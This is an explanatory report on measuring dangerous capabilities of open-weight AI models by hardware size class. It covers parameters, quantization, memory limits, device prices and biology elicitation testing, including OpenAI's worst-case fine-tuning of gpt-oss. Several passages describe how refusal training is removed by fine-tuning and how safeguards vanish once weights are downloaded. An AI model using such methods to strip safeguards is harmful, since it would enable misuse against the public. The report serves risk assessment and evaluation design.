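# Tracking dangerous capabilities in open AI models by size class and compute

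## What comparison by size class measures, and why open models call for it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some of these models need a rack of specialised chips, while others run on a laptop. This difference matters a lot for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Comparison by size class groups open models by size and tracks the best in each group over time, to find out which dangerous abilities models that run on ordinary computers already have and when they are likely to gain others.

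### Parameters, compute and open weights

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. A "27B" model has 27 billion parameters. During training, a developer feeds the network vast amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the network's predictions. The network takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy of it has the model.

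Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The developer performs this computation once. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter per training token, so training a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Compute per answer is the computation a model uses each time it responds, roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the calculation counts these active parameters rather than the total. A reasoning model generates long intermediate steps before it answers, which can multiply the number of tokens. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), an article by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes examples of both.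 On the firm's own test suite, the Intelligence Index, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens and scored 42, while Google's Gemma 4 31B generated 39 million and scored 39. Based on tokens multiplied by active parameters, Qwen used a little over twice as much compute as Gemma to score three points higher. Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion per token, scored 37 with about a ninth of the 27B model's compute.

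A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can log or refuse requests, ban accounts, patch flaws or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle to casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but this does little to stop anyone who saved the file or knows someone who did. Fixes to an open model reach only the people who choose to install them.

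Once a model runs on someone else's machine, its developer also can't monitor how it is used or suspend a user's account. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is weak protection. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and an attacker can get the model itself to write the examples. Only one person has to do this, since everyone else can download the altered version.

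Open release still has large benefits. Researchers can look inside the model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, and speakers of a small language can adapt the model to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. It is therefore important to know when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and who could use it to cause harm.

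### Two questions, and a leaderboard that answers one

The best open model of any size can be far more capable than the best one that an ordinary person can run, but people often treat how capable each one is as the same question.

The largest open models need substantial hardware and skill to serve and to retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to come mostly from well-resourced actors. That barrier is mostly gone for a model that runs on a gaming card. An ordinary person can use a giant open model by paying a hosting company for access, but the company sees the requests and can cut the customer off, which restores some of the control that open release gave up. Renting bare chips by the hour falls somewhere between using a hosting company and running a model on your own hardware. So the second question is about use that nobody else can notice.

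In the November 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the open models with 46 on the newest Intelligence Index. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The next six models score between 26 and 33, and the smallest of them has 552 billion parameters. Qwen3.8 27B comes next with 20. It has about a hundredth of Kimi's parameters and is the highest-scoring model in the table that could plausibly fit on a laptop.

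If Moonshot released a model tomorrow that scored 55, the headline score would change, but someone with a laptop could do no more with it than before. If a new 27-billion-parameter model scored 25, a quarter more than the current one, it would still rank only eighth in the table, but it would matter more to anyone worried about private misuse.

On 20 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked Nanbeige4.3-33B first, with 306 on the Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability that the firm draws from many tests. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* showed two new leaders, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, both at 300, with Nanbeige at 299. Nanbeige had not got worse; the firm re-estimates the scores from time to time, so scores from different dates are not comparable.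 The top of the class had barely changed in ability, but the new leaders activate only 3 and 5.4 billion parameters per token, so each token takes a fraction of the arithmetic needed by a model that uses all 33 billion. Someone watching only the top of the overall ranking would have missed this change, because Inkling 2 Mini scores less than half of what Kimi does on the Intelligence Index.

The gap between the two answers depends heavily on the test, so any claim that small models have "caught up" or are hopelessly behind needs to name the test. In August 2026, on an older version of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B scored one point below two much larger models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion (Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). On the newer, harder version, it trails GLM-5.3 by 12 points.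 GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2, which explains part of the wider gap, but the change of test probably accounts for a good deal of it.

The effort setting matters as much. In November, Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 on the Progress Index with its longest reasoning and 262 with reasoning switched off, a 41-point difference from the same weights. On the same day, Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 341 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, only 38 points above the small model's best score. A ranking that fixes size but not compute per answer therefore reflects differences in both the models and the compute they use.

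Grouping models by size at least raises the second question. Artificial Analysis' model pages, such as *Qwen3.5 4B*, compare an open model only with others in its size class: up to 4 billion parameters, 4 to 40 billion, 40 to 150 billion, or more than 150 billion. The research group Epoch AI separates the questions by measuring lag, the time between an ability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in a given group. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models of any size were about four months behind the closed ones as of May 2026, and that models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind as of August 2025.

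### How falling costs spread a capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the clearest account of why abilities move down to smaller budgets. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h stands for the price of hardware. Those operations yield a performance of p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of compute achieves. Performance therefore depends on investment as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve every year, so performance rises at each level of investment, and reaching a given performance takes less money.

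For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months. Together, these gains would cut the cost roughly 160-fold over four years, not far from the actual 200-fold drop.

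When that curve shifts, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which they call the performance effect. The same improvement produces both effects, so whatever lets a small laboratory reproduce last year's best model also lets the richest laboratory build a better one.

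Three actors might gain the same dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, at different times. The first is a large investor who spends heavily to push the frontier forward, the second is a company with a decent budget and no such ambition, and the third is an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with this capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, but may not know it, because without rigorous testing some dangerous abilities come to light only after many people have access. After further improvement, the company can train such a model too. By then, in the version described in Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor has already reached a second, more dangerous capability. The individual reaches the first capability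 last.

Heim and Pilz call the interval between discovery and wide spread the critical period. This is the time available for preparing defences, and tracking small models is largely an attempt to estimate how long it lasts.

In this model, small actors eventually catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra investment has improved them very little since, so everyone else has been able to catch up. Steeply diminishing returns have much the same effect. Small actors do not catch up if the leaders keep raising their spending or keep their best methods secret. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and Pilz and colleagues saw secrecy becoming more common.

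For dangerous capabilities, what a model can do may matter more than how far it trails the leader. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model that can do that, and the existence of a better model doesn't stop them. The better model protects the hospital only if someone uses it for defence, for instance to find and fix vulnerabilities first. That might work for software, but Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not readily yield a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

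The account also assumes that actors have only the models they train themselves, which is not true when weights are open. No laptop owner could pay to train Qwen3.8 27B, but Alibaba paid for it and anyone can download the model for free. Pilz and colleagues recognise this and treat the release of parameters as a way around the investment barrier. Once the weights are public, an individual is limited by the machine they own, so the useful horizontal axis is the size of model that the machine can run.

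### Two curves from one set of scores

With size on that axis, the two effects become two curves that anyone with a list of models, release dates and test scores can draw. Let S(n, t) be the best score that any open model with at most n parameters has reached by date t. The class-score curve plots S over time for a fixed n, which gives the performance effect for one class of machine. The required-size curve plots the smallest n for which S(n, t) is at least a fixed score s, which gives the access effect in parameters instead of dollars.

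The class-score curve and the required-size curve show the same data in two ways. The class-score curve for 30 billion parameters reaches a given score on the day that the required-size curve for that score drops to 30 billion. This holds only if the class includes every model up to its upper limit. With a class of 7 to 9 billion parameters, an unusually good 5-billion-parameter model would lower the required-size curve without raising the class-score curve.

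The April article by Artificial Analysis provides enough data for a rough sketch of each curve. Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, scored 10 on the index of the time, and Gemma 4 31B scored 39 about a year later. Gemma 4 still scored 32 with reasoning switched off, so most of the rise did not come from longer answers. As an example of required size, Alibaba's Qwen3 reached a score of 30 in a mid-2025 update with 235 billion parameters, and by April 2026 Gemma 4 26B A4B scored 31 with about a ninth as many. These figures illustrate how to read the curves, but they are not a measured rate, because they cover only a handful of models and the earlier ones were not necessarily the best of their class at the time.

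The height of a class-score curve depends on the units of the test, and a rise from 20 to 25 on one index has no fixed equivalent on another. A required-size curve avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a model passed a set mark, and it is measured in model size, which computer owners can compare with their own hardware. But developers release models at only a few sizes, so the curve falls in steps, and one lucky release can look like a trend. Readers can also mistake a fall in required size for a fall in training cost. A developer can make a smaller model reach the mark by spending more on training it, and Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models had grown about threefold a year since 2022.

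For a hazardous ability, the vertical axis has to show results on a test of that ability, and the mark has to be a threshold capability, a level of dangerous skill set in advance. General scores can't replace this test. Qwen3.5 27B equalled a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the overall index but did far worse on factual knowledge, which some kinds of harm may depend on.

The work therefore starts with defining the size class, because a trend measured for the wrong machines is not useful. Researchers then test the models in that class, with enough effort to bring out the most that each can do, before they measure the trend. The trend alone is a poor guide to next year, so they also need to find its causes and judge which of them will last. They can then forecast when a threshold capability will reach a given machine, and governments, developers and defenders can decide what to do before it does.

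## Defining the class: parameters, memory and speed

Researchers can define a size class by total parameters, active parameters, memory, speed or price, and the choice can put the same model in very different classes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters, which makes it a large model, but it activates only 5.1 billion per token, which is comparable to models small enough for a cheap laptop. Its file takes up 63 GB, so it needs an expensive laptop.

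Total parameters are the easiest basis for defining a size class. Developers of open models nearly always publish the number, it never changes, and a researcher can sort thousands of models by it. Active parameters show roughly how fast a model runs, but not whether it fits in the machine's memory. A memory limit restricts the class to models that fit, and a minimum speed excludes those that load but take all night to produce one answer. Price is the best indicator of who can get the machine, but computer prices rose so much in 2026 that a class defined by price would have shrunk without any change in the models.

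Memory is the best starting point for defining the class, because it is usually what limits the models someone can run on an ordinary computer. But a model has no single memory requirement, because anyone can compress it.

### The memory formula on real files

A byte is eight bits, so a model's memory need is roughly:

memory in GB ≈ (billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + room for context + room for the operating system

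Developers have traditionally published weights at 16 bits each, which comes to 54 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. The usual method divides them into small blocks, keeps one scale factor per block, and rounds each weight to the nearest of a few levels (16 levels at four bits, 4 at two bits). The scale factors also take up space, so a "4-bit" file usually averages a little over 4 bits per parameter.

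Rearranged, the formula gives a file's bits per parameter as its size in GB times 8, divided by the number of parameters in billions. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article about what runs on a 128 GB MacBook Pro, lists file sizes for three examples.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 15 GB | 4.4 |
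| gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 63 GB | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 86.7 GB | 2.4 |

andreaborio's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DS4-GGUF* lists the exact size of a copy of the DeepSeek file as 86.72 billion bytes, or 80.76 GiB. The article gives 80.8 GB, which would work out at 2.3 bits, but a GiB is a binary gigabyte, about 7% larger than a decimal one, and people often label both "GB". If the other two sizes contain the same mistake, Qwen's figure rises to 4.8 bits and gpt-oss-120B's to 4.6. A 7% error rarely matters for a small model, but it can determine whether a 120 GB file fits on a 128 GB machine.

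The context term is the memory used for the text the model is working on. The model keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculated how large a model fits on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory (22.4 GiB by Epoch's conversion). A context of 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB and the supporting software takes about 2 GiB. That leaves nearly 14 GiB for weights, enough for about 27 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes (4.3 bits) each. The same calculation for the 32 GB RTX 5090 gives about 40 billion.

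Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would enlarge the cache to 15 GiB. On the same assumptions, the limits would fall to about 11 billion parameters on the older card and 25 billion on the newer one. So if a class doesn't state a context length, its parameter limit can be wrong by a factor of two.

These limits are probably too low for current models. Manufacturers build memory chips in binary sizes, so a "24 GB" card holds about 24 GiB. Without Epoch's conversion, the 8,000-token limits rise to roughly 31 and 46 billion parameters. Many newer models also have a more compact cache than Epoch assumed.

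### How a model changes class after its release

DeepSeek V4 Flash is too big for a 128 GB laptop in the form its developer published. A later version takes 156 GB in DeepSeek's own format, according to blog.asadfaizee.is-a.dev's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 GGUF*, which reproduces measurements by the software company Unsloth. A programmer known as antirez, who had no part in training the model, produced an 86.7 GB file of it without retraining. This allowed a model that had needed a 256 GB machine to run on a 128 GB one.

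The mixture-of-experts design helps with this kind of compression. The "experts" are blocks of weights, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Together, the experts make up about 96% of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Antirez stored them at a little over 2 bits per weight and kept the parts that every token passes through, such as the attention layers, at 8 bits or more. This keeps the average near 2 bits, and the parts used for every token lose very little precision.

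Compression still lowers quality considerably. In Unsloth's measurements, the 86.7 GB file's most likely next token matched the original's only 78% of the time. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 6.15, against 4.53 for the original. The Hugging Face article nevertheless lists the uncompressed model's server score as the laptop's score. It estimates that 4-bit compression lowers the score by 1 to 3 index points and the 2-bit mixture by slightly more. DeepSeek V4 Flash led Qwen3.6 27B by only one point on that index, so the smaller model may well have been better on an actual laptop.

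The best public data on this trade-off are for GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the developer, Z.ai, released the weights under the permissive MIT license. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists each compressed version's size, memory requirement and "top-1 accuracy", which appears to mean how often the compressed version's most likely next token matches the full model's. The bits per parameter in the table are calculated from the file sizes.

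| Unsloth's label | File size | Bits per parameter | Top-1 accuracy | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 93 GB | 2.3 | 71% | 100 GB |
| 2-bit | 109 GB | 2.7 | 78% | 115 GB |
| 3-bit | 120 GB | 3.0 | 82% | 128–150 GB |
| 4-bit | 200 GB | 5.0 | 92% | 162–210 GB |
| Uncompressed | 642 GB | 16.0 | 100% | 650 GB |

The "1-bit" file averages 2.3 bits per parameter because only some of its weights are stored at such low precision. A rule that admits "2-bit models" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether to use the label or the average.

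How much harm a mismatch does depends on the task. Many of the differing tokens will be harmless synonyms, but in a long chain of reasoning one wrong step can spoil everything after it. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (Potanin, 2026) offers somewhat reassuring evidence. Potanin asked several large open models to write the same small phone app, and a 3-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 produced the most complete one, slightly ahead of the 4-bit version. Each model ran one prompt once, so the order could easily be luck, but 3-bit compression clearly hadn't ruined the model. Potanin rates the lowest compression level of Kimi-K2.5 as unusable for code.

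### Why speed depends on bandwidth and active parameters

To produce a token, the chip has to fetch every active weight from memory. For a single user on a home machine, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic itself. The top speed is therefore about:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ (billions of active parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8)

Apple (2026) gives a memory bandwidth of 614 GB/s for its M5 Max laptop chip and 307 GB/s for the M5 Pro. Qwen3.6 27B uses all of its weights for every token, so the chip has to read 15 GB per token. This limits the model to about 41 tokens per second on the M5 Max and 20 on the M5 Pro.

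The effect of a mixture-of-experts design is easiest to see on the previous chip, the M4 Max, which has a memory bandwidth of 546 GB/s. An older dense model with 70 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, reads about 40 GB per token, so its ceiling is 14 tokens per second. Hugging Face reports 8 to 12 in practice. gpt-oss-120B has far more parameters in total but reads less than 3 GB per token. Its theoretical ceiling is about 200 tokens per second, but it runs at 40 to 60 because it reads so little data that other work takes up most of the time. The formula is therefore a much better guide to the speed of dense models.

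DeepSeek V4 Flash needed both tricks to become a laptop model. A dense model with the same file size would fit in 128 GB, but the M5 Max could read the whole file at most seven times a second.

Models usually run much more slowly once their files are too large to fit in memory. Potanin's server had 576 GB of memory in total and ran the 480 GB version of Kimi-K2.5 at 17 tokens per second. It ran the 622 GB version at 7.9, less than half the speed for a file only 30% larger, presumably because part of the file had to come from disk.

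Mixture-of-experts models cope better with this than dense ones, because each token needs only a few experts and software can keep the most used ones in memory. On a MacBook Pro with 64 GB, andreaborio reports 10 to 14 tokens per second for the 86.7 GB DeepSeek file, with the rest streaming from the drive. Those runs generated only 64 tokens each, so they are weak evidence of speed on long answers. In *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, aj9o9 describes a similar workaround that splits the model's 87.3 GB file between a 24 GB gaming card and 64 GB of system memory. This version is compressed to 2.18 bits per parameter, and its perplexity is about two and a half times that of the uncompressed model. A user who accepts slow or poor answers can therefore run a model in a smaller class than the memory formula would assign it.

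### Four classes in use

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, because compression increasingly lets them run on cheap hardware. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a model at that limit takes 17 GB and fits on a 24 GB card. Defining the class by parameter count alone made it possible to track more than 5,000 models. But it excludes models such as Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which at 4 bits takes 19 GB, only 4 GB more than Qwen3.6 27B, and should run much faster than that model because it activates only 3 billion parameters per token.

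Puri also compares the demands of misuse campaigns with the bandwidth and arithmetic speed of two reference chips, Nvidia's V100 and Apple's M2 Ultra, but not with their memory capacity. Puri measured the models at 16 bits per parameter, which means a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB. A V100 holds at most 32 GB, so the largest models in the class would need compression or a second card.

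Epoch AI's class covers models that fit on a single top gaming card, with a limit of 28 billion parameters in the RTX 4090 era and 40 billion in the RTX 5090 era. This ties the class to a product that people buy. All the weights must fit in the card's own memory, which Epoch acknowledges puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. For example, gpt-oss-120B falls outside the class, although someone with enough system memory could run it at a usable speed.

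The 128 GB MacBook Pro class in the Hugging Face article includes much larger models. A model qualifies if it fits at "a usable quantization", normally 4-bit but also 2-bit mixtures, and runs at 5 tokens per second or more. The speed requirement excludes almost nothing on this machine, because at 614 GB/s the chip can read 123 GB, nearly its whole memory, five times a second. Only a huge dense model or a very long context could reduce the speed below 5 tokens per second. According to the article, speed drops by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens of context.

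The largest of the four machines is a desktop with 256 GB. The blog jyn.dev argues that GLM-5.3 Flash, which the author considers a serious hacking risk, can run on "stock consumer hardware", and names Apple's M5 Mac Studio at about $9,500. That price matches Notebookcheck's listing of $5,499 with 96 GB, plus $4,000 for the upgrade to 256 GB.

The author guessed at 30 tokens per second before the Mac Studio shipped. That speed would require reading about 340 GB a second from the 4-bit file, little more than half the bandwidth of Apple's best laptop chip, so the guess looks reasonable. Whether the model fits in memory is less clear. Unsloth asks for 162 to 210 GB at 4 bits, but Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3-Flash — Backpack GGUF* estimates 264 GB for a file of about 194 GB. The estimate leaves 70 GB for everything besides the file, which looks generous, and a shorter context should need less.

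If the lowest compression levels count, even this class has no obvious upper limit. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* reports about 21.6 tokens per second from a "1-bit" version of the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on an earlier 256 GB Mac Studio.

### What counts as consumer hardware

Most consumers don't own machines like these. *8GB of RAM is back on laptops* (Freedman, 2026) found that Dell, Acer, Microsoft and others were returning to 8 GB in June, after a short period in which 16 GB was standard. In November, *Bad news, budget fans* (Amir, 2026) reported that the co-chief executive of Asus expected basic PCs to go from 16 GB to 8 GB. By December, analysts were forecasting an even worse market in 2027, and Hunt (2026) was asking readers about 4 GB machines in *Is 2027 the year that 4GB laptops make a comeback?*

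An 8 GB laptop running its operating system and other programs has room for a 4-bit model of perhaps 7 billion parameters. Qwen3.6 27B, which people often describe as a laptop model, doesn't fit comfortably even in 16 GB.

The RTX 5090 gaming card is consumer hardware in that shops sell it to the public for games, but it is the top of the range. Epoch put its price at under $2,500 in 2025, excluding the rest of the computer. The 128 GB MacBook Pro is a professional machine. Fully equipped, it cost $7,349 at its launch in March 2026, according to AppleInsider, before Apple raised its prices. The 256 GB Mac Studio costs more than ten times as much as the entry-level Mac mini. Calling either Apple machine "consumer hardware" is misleading, and "privately affordable" would be more accurate.

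The difference matters because the two names imply different numbers of possible users. Almost any adult in a rich country can get a 16 GB computer, while a $9,500 desktop takes savings and planning. But the price would hardly deter a criminal group that expects to steal millions, and buying an expensive computer attracts no attention. Puri points out that US export controls do not restrict MacBook chips. A hazard report should therefore cover both kinds of machine and present their results separately.

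### The memory shortage

AI data centres have bought so much memory in 2026 that little is left for everyone else. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price per unit of memory rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier, though part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive chips.

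Computer makers have passed some of the rise in memory costs on to buyers. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple raised the price of its cheapest laptop from $599 to $699 in June and called the jump in memory costs the fastest it had ever seen for a component. The previous entry-level Mac mini launched at $599 and rose to $799 in June, and the new one costs $899, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New Mac Mini and Mac Studio Are Now Available to Pre-Order* (2026).

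Forecasters expect slower increases but no return to the old prices. The research firm TrendForce predicts a rise of 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) adds that consumer electronics makers are struggling to absorb the cost. For 2027, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives rises of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. Compounded with the rise in late 2026, these would leave prices 19 to 51% above their third-quarter 2026 level by the end of 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. However, industry sources in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expect shipments from the leading makers to fall by 30 to 50% for two or three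 quarters.

If this is right, the hardware side of the trend will stall or reverse for a while. New budget laptops will hold smaller models than last year's did, so any new capability on them will have to come from better small models. Determined users will be less affected, because they can keep using the machines they already own and second-hand hardware is plentiful. Puri notes that ten V100 cards would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

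### Why a class has to stay fixed

A trend within a class is supposed to show how much the models have improved. If the class limits change during the series, the trend also includes changes in hardware, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Epoch's gaming-card limit rose by 43%, from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters, when the RTX 5090 replaced the RTX 4090. Comparing the best models under each limit therefore counts some of the hardware improvement as model improvement. Epoch's series shows what a buyer of the latest card can run, which is useful to know, but it needs a second line that keeps the limit at 28 billion.

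The MacBook Pro's memory limit has stayed at 128 GB since 2023, but its bandwidth has risen from 400 to 614 GB/s over three generations of chip. The class's rule on compression also loosened as 2-bit mixtures became common. At 4.5 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Flash would take 160 GB and fall outside the class.

Hardware limits can also fall. In March 2026 Apple withdrew the 512 GB Mac Studio, Notebookcheck reported. In August Apple (2026) announced a new version with up to 512 GB. If a class were defined by "the largest desktop Apple sells", its memory limit would have halved and then doubled within a year, even though no AI models had changed.

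### A recommended specification

The class limits should be fixed amounts of memory. A simple rule is to reserve a fifth of the memory, or 4 GB if that is more, for context, the operating system and other programs. The table shows how much this leaves for weights and how many parameters fit at 4.5 bits each.

| Memory class | Available for weights | Total parameters at 4.5 bits | Example and price in 2026 |
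|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 4 GB | about 7 billion | basic new laptops |
| 16 GB | 12 GB | about 21 billion | Mac mini, $899 |
| 32 GB | 26 GB | about 45 billion | Mac Studio (36 GB), $2,499 |
| 128 GB | 102 GB | about 180 billion | MacBook Pro, up to $7,349 in March |
| 256 GB | 205 GB | about 360 billion | Mac Studio, about $9,500 |

The speed floor should be 5 tokens per second, measured with 32,000 tokens already in the context rather than at the start of a conversation. That length leaves room for the question, some documents and a 20,000-token answer. If a model's cache needs more memory than the reserve, the space for weights should shrink by the difference. Five tokens per second is slow, but it produces 432,000 tokens a day, or about 21 answers of that length, and someone working in private can leave the machine running overnight. Tasks such as hacking, where a model may have to try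 hundreds of things in a row, can need many more tokens, so testers should also report the measured speed.

The main series should include only files that average at least 4 bits per parameter, calculated from the file size rather than taken from the label, with all the weights in memory. A second series should allow any compression and streaming from disk, as long as the model meets the speed floor. It shows the earliest date a determined user could have had a capability. For both series, testers should test the compressed file itself, because scores from the developer's server come from a different and usually better model. They should also record when a suitable file first appeared, which may be after the weights were released.

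The definition should not include price, but every update should list the cheapest new machine that qualifies. Under these rules, Qwen3.6 27B is a 32 GB model and gpt-oss-120B is a 128 GB model. DeepSeek V4 Flash enters the 128 GB class only in the second series, and GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits needs the $9,500 desktop.

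## Testing the most a model can do, with biology as the example

A published test score usually describes a model as its developer released it, with a standard prompt and its refusals in place. Someone who has the weights can rewrite the prompt, connect the model to a search engine, try again as often as they like and use a version that no longer refuses. Elicitation is the effort testers make to find out how much such a person could get from the model. Too little elicitation makes a whole size class look safer than it is. If testers work harder on one model than on another, the ranking partly reflects the difference in effort.

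Biology has some of the best-developed tests of dangerous ability. It also shows how far a test score can be from real harm.

### Setting the threshold before the test

A usable threshold is the "High" rating for biology in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. Nobody can test this directly, so testers give models written tests and use human experts' scores as pass marks.

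*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a good example, TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that are not online. They then introduced errors, described the failed result, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve independent experts answered one question on each of 52 procedures, and the pass mark is the 80th percentile of their scores.

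Testers should choose the tests and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise they can nearly always find a test that the model failed and call it decisive. A clear failure is more informative than a pass. A model that can't find the error in a written procedure is unlikely to fix a failed experiment, but one that finds it may still be of little use to a beginner.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

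OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know the worst a capable attacker could do with it. They assumed an attacker who has technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars but can't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they retrained a private copy to stop refusing requests, trained it further in biology and gave it a web browser.

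On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained copy scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. But it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it matched o3 on average and beat the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 by 3 to 5 points.

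Its lead over open models on OpenAI's own tests was mostly small. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on finding errors in procedures. Its results on the threat questions were too close to those of DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to say which model was better. It was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability open models already offered, but would not advance it significantly.

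OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so the study underestimates the worst those models could do, as the paper acknowledges. This strengthens the finding of little net addition, but it also means nobody knows what the best open model of the time could have done with the same retraining and tools.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of judging a model by how much it adds to existing ones. Each release in a series can add very little, yet together they can carry open models past a dangerous level. Something like this seems to be happening. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a new Meta model with gpt-oss-120b and other open models and found no added risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new 501-billion-parameter model with the latest open models, including Kimi K3, and also found no material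 addition. Between those two sets of results, the best open score on a virology test rose from 41% to 56%. A threshold fixed in advance guards against this because it doesn't rise as other open models improve.

### Did anyone test the smaller gpt-oss?

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company ran its dangerous-capability tests only on the 120-billion-parameter model, both as released and in retrained copies. That model needs a 128 GB machine, while the 20-billion-parameter model just about fits the 16 GB class, so there are no results for the model that far more people can run.

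The smaller model is probably also below High, since it is generally weaker. But how far it falls below the larger one is unknown, and general scores can't be used to estimate this because the difference between the models varies so much by subject. At the highest reasoning setting, the 20-billion version scored 92% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 93% for the larger model. On graduate-level science questions the scores were 72% and 80%, and on a set of health conversations 43 and 58. On short factual questions the smaller model got 7% right and the larger one 17%. Biological threats involve both reasoning and facts, so the smaller model could fall almost anywhere between nearly matching the larger one and trailing it by a wide margin, and a web browser might raise its score.

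The study therefore can't support a claim that a laptop model matches o3 in biology, and it doesn't directly show that the laptop version is safe.

### Ability and willingness

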